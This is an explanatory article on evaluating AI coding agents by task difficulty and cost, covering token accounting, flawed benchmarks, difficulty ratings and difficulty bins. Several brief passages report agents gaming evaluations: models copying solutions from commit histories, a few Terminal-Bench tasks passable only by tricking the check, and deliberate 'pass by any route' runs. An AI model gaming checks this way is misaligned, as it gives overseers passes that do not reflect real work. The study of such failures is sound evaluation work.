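# Evaluating AI agents by task difficulty and by cost: how to split benchmark results and report pass rate with tokens, money or energy

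## What a benchmark run of an agent records

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools such as a command line or a file editor, without a person guiding each step. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for each. The main result is usually the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's work passes the check. Evaluating agents by difficulty and by cost means reporting separate pass rates for easy and hard tasks, each alongside the money, energy or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) the agent used.

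A task is one problem in a benchmark, together with its check. A run is one try by one agent at one task, from the first call to the model to the final submission. Papers also call a run an attempt, episode, trajectory or rollout. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages the text it reads and decides when the run stops. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks and stress that the choice of scaffold has a large effect on both accuracy and cost.

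### From bug report to verdict

One task in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had filed an issue (a report on GitHub, where the project keeps its code) saying that pylint's diagram generator ignored type hints, which specify what kind of value a variable holds. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository (the project's code) from before anyone fixed the problem.

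Epoch AI, a research group, describes its own set-up for this benchmark in *SWE-bench Verified*. The scaffold is a simple loop. The model reads the prompt and writes its reasoning and a tool call, for instance a command that searches the code for a word. The scaffold executes the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Each such round is called a turn. The model works in a container without network access, and Epoch AI removes all project history later than the issue, so that the model cannot look up the human fix. After each turn, the scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left. The run ends when the model submits or exceeds Epoch AI's limit of 2 million uncached tokens or 20 million cached ones. The output is a patch, a set of line-by-line changes to the code.

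Two groups of tests then determine whether the run passes, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group pass on the old code and are run again to check that the patch broke nothing else. The model sees neither group, and a single failing test fails the run. The verdict can be wrong. In the pylint task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that reads type hints correctly but uses another function name fails with an import error.

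### The rest of the log

Besides the verdict, a well-kept log holds the following for each run.

| Entry | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Turns | Rounds of model call and tool result |
| Uncached input | Tokens the model reads afresh |
| Cached input | Tokens the model rereads from stored computation |
| Output | Tokens the model writes, its reasoning included |
| Time | How long the agent was at work |
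| Money | Token counts multiplied by the provider's prices |

Input makes up nearly all of the tokens, because a language model keeps no memory between calls. Each call has to supply the whole conversation again: the issue, every command so far and everything the commands returned. If the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, the model reads 103,000 tokens on the fiftieth call and 2.7 million over all fifty, although the conversation is only about 105,000 tokens long by then. Over 100 turns it reads 10.4 million, nearly four times as many for twice the turns. In general, the model reads *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* calls, where *s* is the number of tokens in the first prompt and *a* is the number added per turn. The squared term is why Epoch AI describes token use as quadratic. Some scaffolds slow this growth by summarising the conversation once it gets long.

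Providers reduce the cost of rereading by caching, which means storing the computation for text the model has already read and reusing it on the next call. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cheaper coding agents, points out that caching lowers the price of rereading but not the number of tokens the model processes. The three token categories differ in price and in energy, so an evaluator who has only their total cannot accurately calculate what a run cost or how much energy it used.

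In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with the coding agent Claude Code, which used almost a billion tokens. Cached input made up 94.8% of them and output 0.4%. Nearly all the rest were cache writes, meaning new text that the model reads once in full while the provider stores it. These count as uncached input in the table. The field labelled as input in the provider's interface excluded both cache reads and cache writes, so it covered only 0.017% of the tokens. A log of only that field and the output count would have missed more than 99% of the tokens.

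The engineer's trace covers everyday work, in long sessions that ran from one job into the next. The little evidence available suggests that agents reread about as much on benchmarks, even though each task starts fresh. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared four coding agents on bugs that need changes in several places, and cached tokens were 96% of all input. The equivalent share in the engineer's trace was 95%.

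All of these quantities can vary between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on every task in SWE-bench Verified. For the same model on the same task, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and in the most extreme case token use differed by a factor of 30. Whether the agent passes can also change from run to run, which complicates the definition of a pass rate.

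### Three benchmarks and their standing

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in 2024 after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older collection and removed the faulty ones they found. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. An audit of 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve consistently had found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, a sign that those tasks were in its training data. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but studies of agent cost, including one by Bai and colleagues, still use it. When tasks are sorted by difficulty, about 80 of the 500 may look hard mainly because their tests or descriptions are defective.

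Scale AI meant SWE-Bench Pro to be the harder successor. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 1,865 tasks (731 of them public) from 41 repositories, with reference solutions that average 107 lines of code across four files. It has also lost much of its standing. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the company's earlier advice to use the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8, 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

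Terminal-Bench has held up better, largely because its maintainers keep changing it. Agents work at a command line on tasks in software engineering, machine learning, scientific computing, security and system administration. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which had 89 tasks. For version 4.0, in August 2026, the maintainers removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. The current version, 4.1, has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 with more reliable checks. When the first digit of the version number changes, everyone must rerun their agents to get comparable results. If only the second digit changes, regrading the old runs is enough.

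### Pass rate over tasks and over repeated runs

With one run per task, the pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks. With several runs per task, evaluators usually average within each task first and then across tasks, so that every task counts equally. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* does this with three runs per task. It gives zero to any run that crashes, exceeds the time limit or ends in a refusal on safety grounds, so the average depends partly on what counts as a failure.

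Running an agent three times at each task also makes it possible to report Pass@1, Pass@3 and Pass³. Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate, the share of all runs that pass. Pass@3 is the share of groups of three runs in which at least one passes, and Pass³ is the share in which all three pass. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measures for 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. Its December 2026 version covers 19 models in up to five scaffolds, each at three effort settings, with 84,600 runs in 28,200 groups of three. Pass@1 was 42.9%, Pass@3 was 59.9% and Pass³ was 26.5%.

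So the same runs give a success rate of 27%, 43% or 60%, depending on the definition. Pass³ suits a user who plans to run the agent unsupervised on a recurring job. A user who can pick the good result out of three can use pass@3, but it overstates the agent's performance for anyone else.

The gaps between the three rates also reflect how much the tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its runs. If every run had had that same chance of passing, about 95% of the groups of three would have had at least one pass, and about 24% would have had three. The actual figures were 75.1% and 48.8%, because Astra passed some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Differences between scaffolds are too small to explain this pattern, since Astra's pass rate stayed between 55% and 65% in all five. Erratic grading is a real concern when a language model grades 90 of the 100 tasks,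 but it would make the pattern weaker. Most of the pattern must come from the tasks, though a task can be hard for mundane reasons. In 828 of 846 runs at the restaurant task the agent picked the right place, but only 220 passed, mostly because the answers did not name the files they relied on.

### What a single pass rate leaves out

The mean pass rate over tasks of mixed difficulty can stay the same even when an agent changes a lot. If 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are hard, and a new version of an agent loses 20 of those and gains 20 of the others, the pass rate does not change, but the agent is much worse for someone who bought it for the hard tasks. Without gains elsewhere, the pass rate falls by four percentage points, which a reader could easily attribute to chance. Tasks that every agent passes dilute changes on the remaining tasks further. The Terminal-Bench maintainers remove a task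 once every model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five.

The other omission is cost. An agent that tried each ShellBench task three times and submitted a correct result whenever it had one would raise the average from 42.9% to 59.9% (Pass@3) with no improvement in the model, for up to three times the money. The agent would need a way to tell which result was right, but programming tasks often come with example tests it could use. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued early on for controlling evaluations for cost for this reason. It found that plain retrying did about as well as elaborate agents on a set of short programming problems, and that agents of similar accuracy differed in cost by almost a factor of 100.

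Such gaps persist among newer models. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5% at an estimated $1.10 per run, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% at $0.19. In their Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard evaluations, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. As late as 2025, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that evaluations rarely report what agents cost, but some leaderboards now do. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* lists cost, tokens, turns and working time per task beside each agent's score. However, these are averages over whole benchmarks, so an agent that saves money by giving up early on hard tasks can look economical.

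## Measuring how hard a task is, independently of the agents compared

To catch an agent that saves money by giving up early on hard tasks, an evaluator has to know which tasks are hard. The agents' own failures are a poor guide because some are due to chance. The evaluator needs a reference measure, a rating of each task's difficulty that is set before the comparison and doesn't come from the agents compared. Possible measures range from token counts to the time people take to do the tasks, but none is good enough alone.

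### Input length

The amount a model must read could mean the length of the prompt, the size of the repository, or the largest input to any single call during a run.

Prompt length is the easiest measure of difficulty to compute, but a short bug report can describe a problem deep in the code. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, trained a program to predict which agents pass which tasks, using a language model's ratings of each task. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.786 when the language model saw only the problem statement and 0.845 when it also saw the repository, the tests and the reference solution. So the prompt reflects only part of what makes a task hard, and its length alone presumably reflects even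 less.

Repository size has a simpler flaw in that it gives nearly the same rating to all tasks from one repository. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied 18 issues from two open-source projects, 15 of them from a single repository of 8 million lines. The maintainers needed between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, but a rating by repository size would hide most of that spread.

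The largest input of any call is more informative. Because each call repeats the conversation so far, the largest input shows roughly how much text the agent had gathered by the longest point of its run. *Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study of the energy that software agents use, rated the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified this way, using a reference run by a separate agent that serves only to rate the task. The largest input stayed below 32,000 tokens in 36 tasks and exceeded 96,000 in 22. Pass rates fell with each step to a longer input group for all 20 agent configurations tested, so the measure tracks difficulty. It needs only one logged run per task.

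However, a single run is a noisy basis for grouping tasks. Bai and colleagues found a twofold spread in total tokens between runs of the same task. Total tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of turns, while the largest input grows in proportion to the number of turns, so this spread corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in the largest input. A task whose largest input is 80,000 tokens in its longest run would reach about 57,000 in its shortest. Cho and colleagues divided tasks at 64,000 tokens, so the task's group would depend on which run they used.

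The measure also depends on the model and scaffold used for the reference run. A model that searches for exact function names reads less than one that opens whole files, and a scaffold that summarises long conversations keeps the input short on any task. In their definition, Cho and colleagues do not name the model used for the reference run. If it was one of the two Qwen models used in the agents they compared, that model's weaknesses affected both the difficulty ratings and the agents' results.

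The context window (the most text a model can read in one call) limits how well input length can measure difficulty. Cho and colleagues ran their models with a limit of 131,072 tokens, so a task that needs 300,000 looks no harder than one that needs 130,000. Input length may also reflect the reference agent's mistakes rather than the task's difficulty. An agent can produce a long input on an easy task by misreading the issue and opening twenty wrong files, or a short input on a hard task by giving up after five turns. Recording whether the reference run passed helps, but dropping the failed runs would remove many of the hardest tasks.

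### Human time

The time a person needs to complete a task does not depend on any agent, and the easiest way to get a figure is to estimate it. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI estimated how long each fix would take an experienced developer, choosing among broad ranges from under 15 minutes to over four hours. Nobody timed the work, and all tasks in the same range count as equally difficult.

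METR timed contractors on its tasks and rated each task by the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half, so a few very slow attempts do not dominate the rating. The geometric mean also predicted models' performance better than the ordinary mean did. METR then fitted a curve to agents' success against human time.

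Two errors bias these ratings in opposite directions, and nobody knows how far they cancel. Counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed longest tend to drop out. METR's pay scheme made this worse, since contractors could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on. The distortion is greatest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The opposite error arises because the contractors did not know the code, and METR expects people with so little background to take longer than a project's regular contributors.

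A more basic problem is that the time a task takes people does not always match how hard it is for agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples of tasks that are quick for people but hard for AI systems. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer through its screen, sorts tasks by the time a person would need and, separately, by how agents fared. Of the tasks that would take a person over two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents. Of those under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. On this benchmark, a long human time is a fairly good sign that agents will struggle, but a short one is almost no help in predicting difficulty, because agents find it hard to click through an interface.

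Elapsed time can also include waiting. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide by a reviewer of Terminal-Bench tasks, distinguishes half an hour spent struggling with a problem from half an hour spent watching software compile. Only the struggling indicates difficulty, so an evaluator who times people should subtract the time they spend waiting for the machine.

### Solve rate across a pool of agents

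If many agents have attempted a benchmark, the share of their runs that passed each task directly measures how hard agents find it. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used the public results of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 101 agents had tried each of 89 tasks five times. With about 500 runs per task, chance has little effect on each task's pass rate.

A task's measured difficulty depends on which agents are in the pool. Ndzomga tried to predict agents' overall scores from their results on a subset of tasks. The best method explained 90% of the variation in scores when the data could include other agents with the same scaffold, but 65% when it could not. The ranking of agents was much more stable, with a correlation of at least 0.90 throughout. How hard a task is thus depends partly on the scaffold, so a pass rate from one pool is not an absolute measure of difficulty.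 Pools also become outdated as agents improve. According to the Terminal-Bench guide, many tasks that seemed reasonable for version 2 would now be too easy.

Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, corrects for differences in who attempted what. It gives each agent an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *β*, and estimates all of them together from the table of passes and failures. In the simplest version, which Ge and colleagues use, the probability of a pass is

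*P* = 1/(1 + exp(*β* − *θ*)).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. If only the strongest agents try one task, only the weakest try another, and half of each group passes, both tasks have a pass rate of 50%, but the first has a higher difficulty under IRT. Ge and colleagues also split each agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold, which lets them combine leaderboards that have few agents in common.

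The best published evidence that different measures of difficulty agree comes from IRT. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted an IRT model with an extra parameter for how sharply each task separates strong agents from weak ones, then compared the resulting difficulties with METR's human times. Difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (a correlation of 0.9), and each additional unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time. But METR's tasks take from a few seconds to many hours, and almost any correlation is high over such a wide range. The agreement would probably be weaker among the issues in SWE-bench Verified, most of which are short.

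*BRIDGE* then infers human times for SWE-bench Verified from the IRT difficulties. These times are solve rates expressed in minutes, so an evaluator should not treat them as independent evidence of difficulty.

Researchers can also estimate a task's difficulty without having any agent attempt it. Ge and colleagues trained a simple regression to predict IRT difficulty from a task's text, code, tests and solution, then applied it to tasks it had not seen. This method reached an AUC of 0.845 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.718 using only each agent's average pass rate and 0.945 using IRT with the real results. When they trained on three benchmarks and predicted a fourth, SWE-bench Pro, the best AUC was only 0.696. Such ratings are rough, but an agent's luck on a task does not affect that task's rating.

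### Structural parameters and authors' labels

When a program generates the tasks, the evaluator can judge their difficulty from the program's settings. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) built ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in Odoo, software that companies use to manage orders, stock and production. The agent typically has to meet customers' orders on time and as cheaply as possible, by buying goods, making them or both. A solver finds the best possible plan for each task before any agent sees it, so the evaluator knows exactly how many orders, constraints and decision variables the task has.

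Across 16,159 runs, agents passed less often on tasks with more manufacturing orders, purchase orders, vendors, production lines, constraints and variables. But tasks with more sales orders already entered in the system were slightly easier (a correlation of 0.107), because they left the agent less to do.

The depth of the bill of materials, meaning how many layers of parts the factory must make from other parts, had a correlation near zero because the generator kept depth within a narrow range. This result therefore doesn't show that depth is unimportant. The ratio of stock to demand also had a correlation near zero, for a similar reason.

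The counts partly measure how many chances an agent has to make a mistake. An easy ERP-Bench task has 56 checks on average and a hard one has 123, and most of these are constraints that a run has to satisfy to pass. If an agent had a 99.5% chance of satisfying each check independently, it would satisfy all 56 in 76% of runs and all 123 in 54%, even though no single step had become harder. Tasks with more checks are therefore harder to pass, but an agent that fails for this reason needs more care rather than more skill.

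Real bug reports have no such settings. The nearest equivalent is the size of the reference solution, which is easy to measure, but a one-line fix can take a day to find.

Many benchmarks use their authors' labels of easy, medium and hard. In ERP-Bench, pass rates fell as the labelled difficulty rose. Agents passed 35.6% of runs on easy tasks, 17.8% on medium ones and 7.8% on hard ones, and the order was the same for agents that wrote code, used a browser or controlled a screen. This is expected, since Rana and Ivanov used the same settings to control difficulty.

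Difficulty labels based on judgement alone deserve less trust. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, including 555 submissions that never entered the benchmark. The most common reason for rejection was that the task was too easy. Agents passed 64% of their runs on those tasks, although people had submitted them to a benchmark meant to be too hard for current agents.

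### Fewest output tokens to a first honest pass

The same record can also be used to measure difficulty by effort. It contains 639 tasks with results and 28,801 runs, which cost $105,933. Most of the runs are ordinary attempts by agents. In the rest, the benchmark's maintainers ran the task author's solution, submitted an empty one, or told an agent to pass by any available route. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues call a pass honest if it comes from an ordinary attempt. For each task with at least one honest pass, they took the fewest output tokens that any such pass used.

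They then compared 217 tasks that agents rarely passed with 129 that agents passed more often, leaving out tasks with suspect checks. For each task, they took the passing run with the fewest output tokens. The median was 24,829 tokens in the rarely passed group and 12,388 in the other. The AUC was 0.750 (95% confidence interval 0.700 to 0.801), so a randomly chosen rarely passed task has a 75% chance of having a higher minimum than a randomly chosen task from the other group.

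The published comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the token counts and pass rates come from the same runs, and the minimum of a few numbers tends to be higher than the minimum of many. Suppose that on every task, a successful run used between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens, with every value equally likely. A task with one pass would have an expected minimum of 20,000 tokens, and a task with ten passes about 11,800. The task with one pass would look about 1.7 times as demanding, even though successful runs used the same range of tokens on both. There may well be a real difference too, but the comparison cannot separate it from this effect. Taking the minimum over the same number of passes for each task would remove the problem.

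Lue Chee Lip and colleagues themselves warn that the count mixes reasoning with verbosity, tool use and retries. The count is also undefined for tasks that no agent has passed, so the hardest tasks are left unrated.

### Faulty tasks that look hard

In the Terminal-Bench record, 125 tasks have no honest pass. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put each task through a fixed sequence of checks and assigned it to the first category that applied.

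| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| At least half of the failures come from the infrastructure | 8 |
| Agents can pass only by tricking the check | 4 |
| The author's solution passes every recorded time | 78 |
| Too little evidence to tell | 21 |

Of the 125 tasks, 26 have a demonstrated problem and 78 remain candidates for real difficulty. Agents failed one of the 78 in all 33 attempts, writing a median of 275,373 tokens per attempt. Another task, among the infrastructure failures, has the same pass rate of zero, but all 18 attempts at it broke down before the agent had done any substantial work. Even the difficulty of the 78 is not certain, since for 53 of them the evidence is a single successful run of the author's solution, and a check that accepts that solution may still reject other correct ones.

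Low but nonzero pass rates are no easier to interpret, because a flawed task could have the same rate as one that is simply difficult. Among the rejected submissions that agents had attempted, tasks with ambiguous instructions had an average pass rate of 17%, and broken or erratic ones 18%. Scarce memory or processing power can also lower the pass rate. The Terminal-Bench guide notes that when resources are deliberately tight, a task can pass on one machine and fail on an almost identical one.

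The problem is severe for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited tasks that its model could not solve consistently and found serious faults in most of them. An evaluator who used solve rate in this way to define the hard tasks would mostly be measuring defects.

Measures of difficulty give different results for a task with faulty tests. By solve rate, it ranks among the hardest. By token count, it has no ranking if no agent has passed it. A person who reads the issue and the fix will usually rate it as ordinary, because the fault is in the tests. A task that engineers expect to take 15 minutes but that no agent passes is therefore worth inspecting.

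### Circularity and regression to the mean

Measuring task difficulty by the results of the agents being compared creates false differences between them. Suppose agent A has a 50% chance of passing each of a benchmark's 100 tasks. It tries each task once and fails 50. The evaluator labels those 50 hard and the rest easy, then tests agent B, an exact copy of A.

| | "Hard" tasks (A failed) | "Easy" tasks (A passed) | All tasks |
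|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Agent B (expected) | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% |

B seems to have gained 50 percentage points on hard tasks and lost 50 on easy ones, although the agents are identical and no task is harder than any other. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group picked for extreme results will on average give less extreme results the next time, because the first results were extreme partly by chance.

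More runs reduce the error but don't eliminate it. If A tries every task four times and the evaluator calls a task hard when A passes at most once, about 31 of the 100 tasks will be labeled hard by chance. A will have passed 20% of its runs on those tasks, and B will pass 50%.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller, but it is still large. On ShellBench, 33.4% of the groups of three runs contained both passes and failures (Pass@3 minus Pass³). In such a group, whether it has one pass or two, there is a one-in-three chance that the first run fails and the second passes, so this happens in 11.1% of all groups. Since 57.1% of runs fail, an agent that has just failed a task will pass it on a second try about 19% of the time. A developer who makes an irrelevant change and reruns only the failed tasks can therefore expect nearly a fifth of them to pass.

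Measurements of token use have the same problem. If the evaluator rates difficulty by the input length of agent A's own runs, tasks on which A happened to take unnecessary steps will tend to land in the hard group. Any other agent, or A itself in a new run, will then seem to save tokens on hard tasks.

IRT has the same problem, because it also estimates difficulty from the responses that produce the scores, as Lue Chee Lip and colleagues point out. Using both agents' results equally to estimate difficulty stops chance from favouring one of two equally good agents, but the hard tasks still look harder than they are and the easy ones easier. Ndzomga avoids this problem by choosing the tasks separately for each agent tested, without using that agent's results. The strictest version also leaves out the results of all agents with the same scaffold.

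A noisy measure of difficulty from a separate agent is much less risky. It puts some tasks in the wrong group, which blurs the contrast between easy and hard, but there is no reason to expect its errors to favour either of the agents compared.

### Tests for a reference measure

Evaluators should choose the difficulty measure, and preferably publish every task's rating, before running the agents they are comparing. There are half a dozen measures, and someone who chooses afterwards can usually find one that gives the result they want.

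If the ratings come from runs, they should be averaged over several attempts by an agent separate from those being compared, with a different model and ideally a different scaffold. Averaging four runs per task halves the random error of a single run. Ge and colleagues put the cost of running an average agent through SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so four passes would cost $1,400 to $2,000. That is expensive for one comparison, but the ratings can be reused in many later ones. Repeated runs also show how consistent the measure is. If two reference runs by the same agent order the tasks quite differently, the measure will not agree closely with anything else either.

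The last test is whether a difficulty rating agrees with a second measure of a different kind. Published comparisons mostly compare a rating with agents' success. *BRIDGE* and *OSWorld 2.0* use human time as the rating, ERP-Bench uses generator settings, and the Terminal-Bench record uses output tokens. These comparisons show that a rating predicts failure, but agents also fail when a task is faulty. Faulty tasks would have less effect on a comparison of input length with human time. Cho and colleagues do not report one, although SWE-bench Verified has reviewers' time estimates for the same 500 tasks. The comparison would take an afternoon. Tasks with a short time estimate and a very long input would be worth examining by hand, because either the reference agent got lost or the task is faulty.

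## Difficulty bins and what an overall average conceals

Once every task has a difficulty rating, an evaluator can sort the tasks into bins, each covering a range of ratings, and report a pass rate for each bin. The overall pass rate is a weighted average of the bin rates, so it can stay level while an agent gets worse at hard tasks if gains on easier tasks offset the losses.

### Where to cut

Bins can have equal widths, equal numbers of tasks, or equal widths on a logarithmic scale, where each bin's upper limit is the same multiple of its lower limit. The choice matters most when the ratings cover a wide range. The 170 tasks in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* take people between one second and 30 hours, and 66 of them take 30 seconds or less. With five bins, each method divides these tasks differently.

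| Method | Cut points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours | Tasks of a few seconds share a bin with tasks of several hours |
| Equal count | After every 34 tasks | Tasks of 30 seconds or less fill almost two of the five bins |
| Equal logarithmic steps | About 10 seconds, 1.7 minutes, 17 minutes and 3 hours | Each bin covers a tenfold range |

Logarithmic steps suit human time, because nine extra minutes matter far more for a one-minute task than for a five-hour one. But they don't control how many tasks land in each bin, and they don't work for any measure that can be zero. Bins with equal numbers of tasks have about the same statistical precision, but their cut points depend on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. If the maintainers add 50 easy tasks, the cut points move down and some medium tasks become hard.

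Equal widths work well when the ratings lie close together. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents 388 office tasks, such as writing a report from documents scattered across a company's folders, and groups them by the number of links between the files each task depends on. The groups with 0–2 links, 3–5 links, and six or more hold 33.8%, 36.9% and 29.4% of the tasks. The top group has no upper limit, which keeps it well filled but treats tasks with six links and tasks with twenty as equally difficult.

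Whatever the method, the evaluator should fix the cut points before seeing any results. Suppose agents A and B get different results on five of the 40 hardest tasks. From hardest to easiest, only A passes the first of these five, only B passes the second and third, and only A passes the fourth and fifth. A leads in the hard bin if it ends after the first of these tasks, B leads if it ends after the third, and A leads again if it ends after the fifth. Someone who picks the cut point after seeing the results can therefore put either agent ahead without changing the result of any task.

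The hardest bin often contains very few tasks. When Cho and colleagues divided SWE-bench Verified by input length, only 22 of the 500 tasks fell in the longest group, so a single task changes that group's pass rate by 4.5 percentage points. The best remedy is to add hard tasks. Running the existing ones more often reduces the random variation in each task's result, but 22 tasks remain a narrow sample of hard work. Merging the bin with the one below makes the pass rate more stable but may hide the hard-task results that the bins were meant to show. If merging is unavoidable, the evaluator should set the minimum bin size in advance and still list the results of the hardest tasks individually.

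### The overall change as a weighted sum

Let *w*₁ be the share of the benchmark's tasks that are in bin 1 and *p*₁ the agent's pass rate there, and likewise for the other bins. Each bin contributes its number of tasks times its pass rate to the total number of passes. Dividing by the number of tasks gives the overall pass rate:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

If a second agent attempts the same tasks, the shares are the same, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

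Δ*p* = *w*₁Δ*p*₁ + *w*₂Δ*p*₂ + *w*₃Δ*p*₃ + …

The overall change in pass rate is the sum, over all bins, of each bin's share of the tasks times the change within that bin. This is exact if both averages cover the same tasks. If each agent's average covers only the tasks it solved, the shares differ between agents, and an agent that does better in every bin can have the worse overall average.

An overall average dilutes a loss that is concentrated in the hard tasks. If hard tasks are 5% of a benchmark and an agent's pass rate falls by 30 percentage points on them but stays the same elsewhere, its overall pass rate falls by only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, or six passes on a benchmark of 400 tasks. The same calculation can be used to check published results, since an overall loss of one point is compatible with a loss of 20 points on the hardest 5% of tasks and no change on the rest.

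Six more passes among the 380 easier tasks, a gain of 1.6 points, would cancel the loss. Ordinary scaffold improvements could easily produce that gain.

### Crossings in published results

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 119 tasks in scientific software. Issue-driven tasks require the agent to fix a known bug, expert-exploratory tasks require it to find out why a program gives wrong scientific results, and engineering-integration tasks require it to connect several parts of a program. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, had the highest overall pass rate at 47.9% (57 tasks), compared with 40.3% (48 tasks) for GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold.

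| Task type | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 passes | GPT-5.6-sol passes | Effect on Opus 5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-driven | 52 | 20 | 18 | +1.7 points |
| Expert-exploratory | 49 | 32 | 23 | +7.6 points |
| Engineering-integration | 18 | 5 | 7 | −1.7 points |
| All | 119 | 57 | 48 | +7.6 points |

Opus 5's lead on bug repairs exactly offsets its deficit on engineering tasks, so its overall lead equals its lead on exploratory tasks. It passed 27.8% of engineering tasks, the same as two agents whose overall pass rates are about half its own.

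A gap of two tasks out of 18 is too small to establish that GPT-5.6-sol is better at engineering work. Four of Opus 5's failures also came from faults in running or grading the tasks, and if two of those were on engineering tasks, they could account for the whole gap. The task types also don't form a scale of difficulty. Across all eight agents, the pass rate was 22% on issue-driven tasks, 31% on engineering tasks and 44% on exploratory tasks, so the tasks that sound most routine were the hardest.

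Gains and losses on individual tasks can also cancel out in an average. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol on 91 of the tasks with and without background information about the science. Passes fell from 33 without the information to 29 with it. The agent passed 12 tasks only without the information and eight only with it, so the net loss of four came from 20 changed results. Some of those results would also have changed in a rerun under the same conditions.

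Workspace-Bench shows more clearly how an overall average can conceal a gap on hard tasks. Its annotators label a task easy if the agent only has to find and use the right files, and hard if it has to understand different file formats or trace successive versions of a document. Each task has about 19 yes-or-no criteria. Another AI agent judges whether each is met, and the score is the share met. On a 100-task subset, Codex scored 46.9% overall with Kimi-2.5 and 47.7% with GPT-5.4. On hard tasks, it scored 30.9% and 43.4%, respectively.

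The full benchmark is 14% easy, 53% medium and 33% hard, and the subset has about the same mix. GPT-5.4's advantage of 12.5 points on hard tasks therefore adds 4.1 points to its total. It loses 2.1 of those points on easy tasks, where it trails 42.9% to 58.0%, and 1.1 on medium tasks. That leaves 0.9 points, close to the published difference of 0.8. This pair is the most extreme of several. Among the 28 combinations of model and scaffold, 21 pairs have totals within one point of each other, and six of those pairs differ by at least five points on hard tasks.

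But GPT-5.4 in Codex did slightly better on tasks labeled hard than on tasks labeled easy, so for that agent "hard" describes a kind of work more than a level of difficulty.

In a note on measures of agent capability, METR suggests that an overall average may be enough if every task is equally valuable, or if the order of difficulty is the same for all agents. If tasks are equally valuable, gaining an easy task makes up for losing a hard one. If the order of difficulty is the same, the total shows how far up that order an agent can get. For real agents, the order is only partly the same. In METR's original time study, the average correlation between the tasks that different models could complete was about 0.73.

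### Why cost follows the hard tasks

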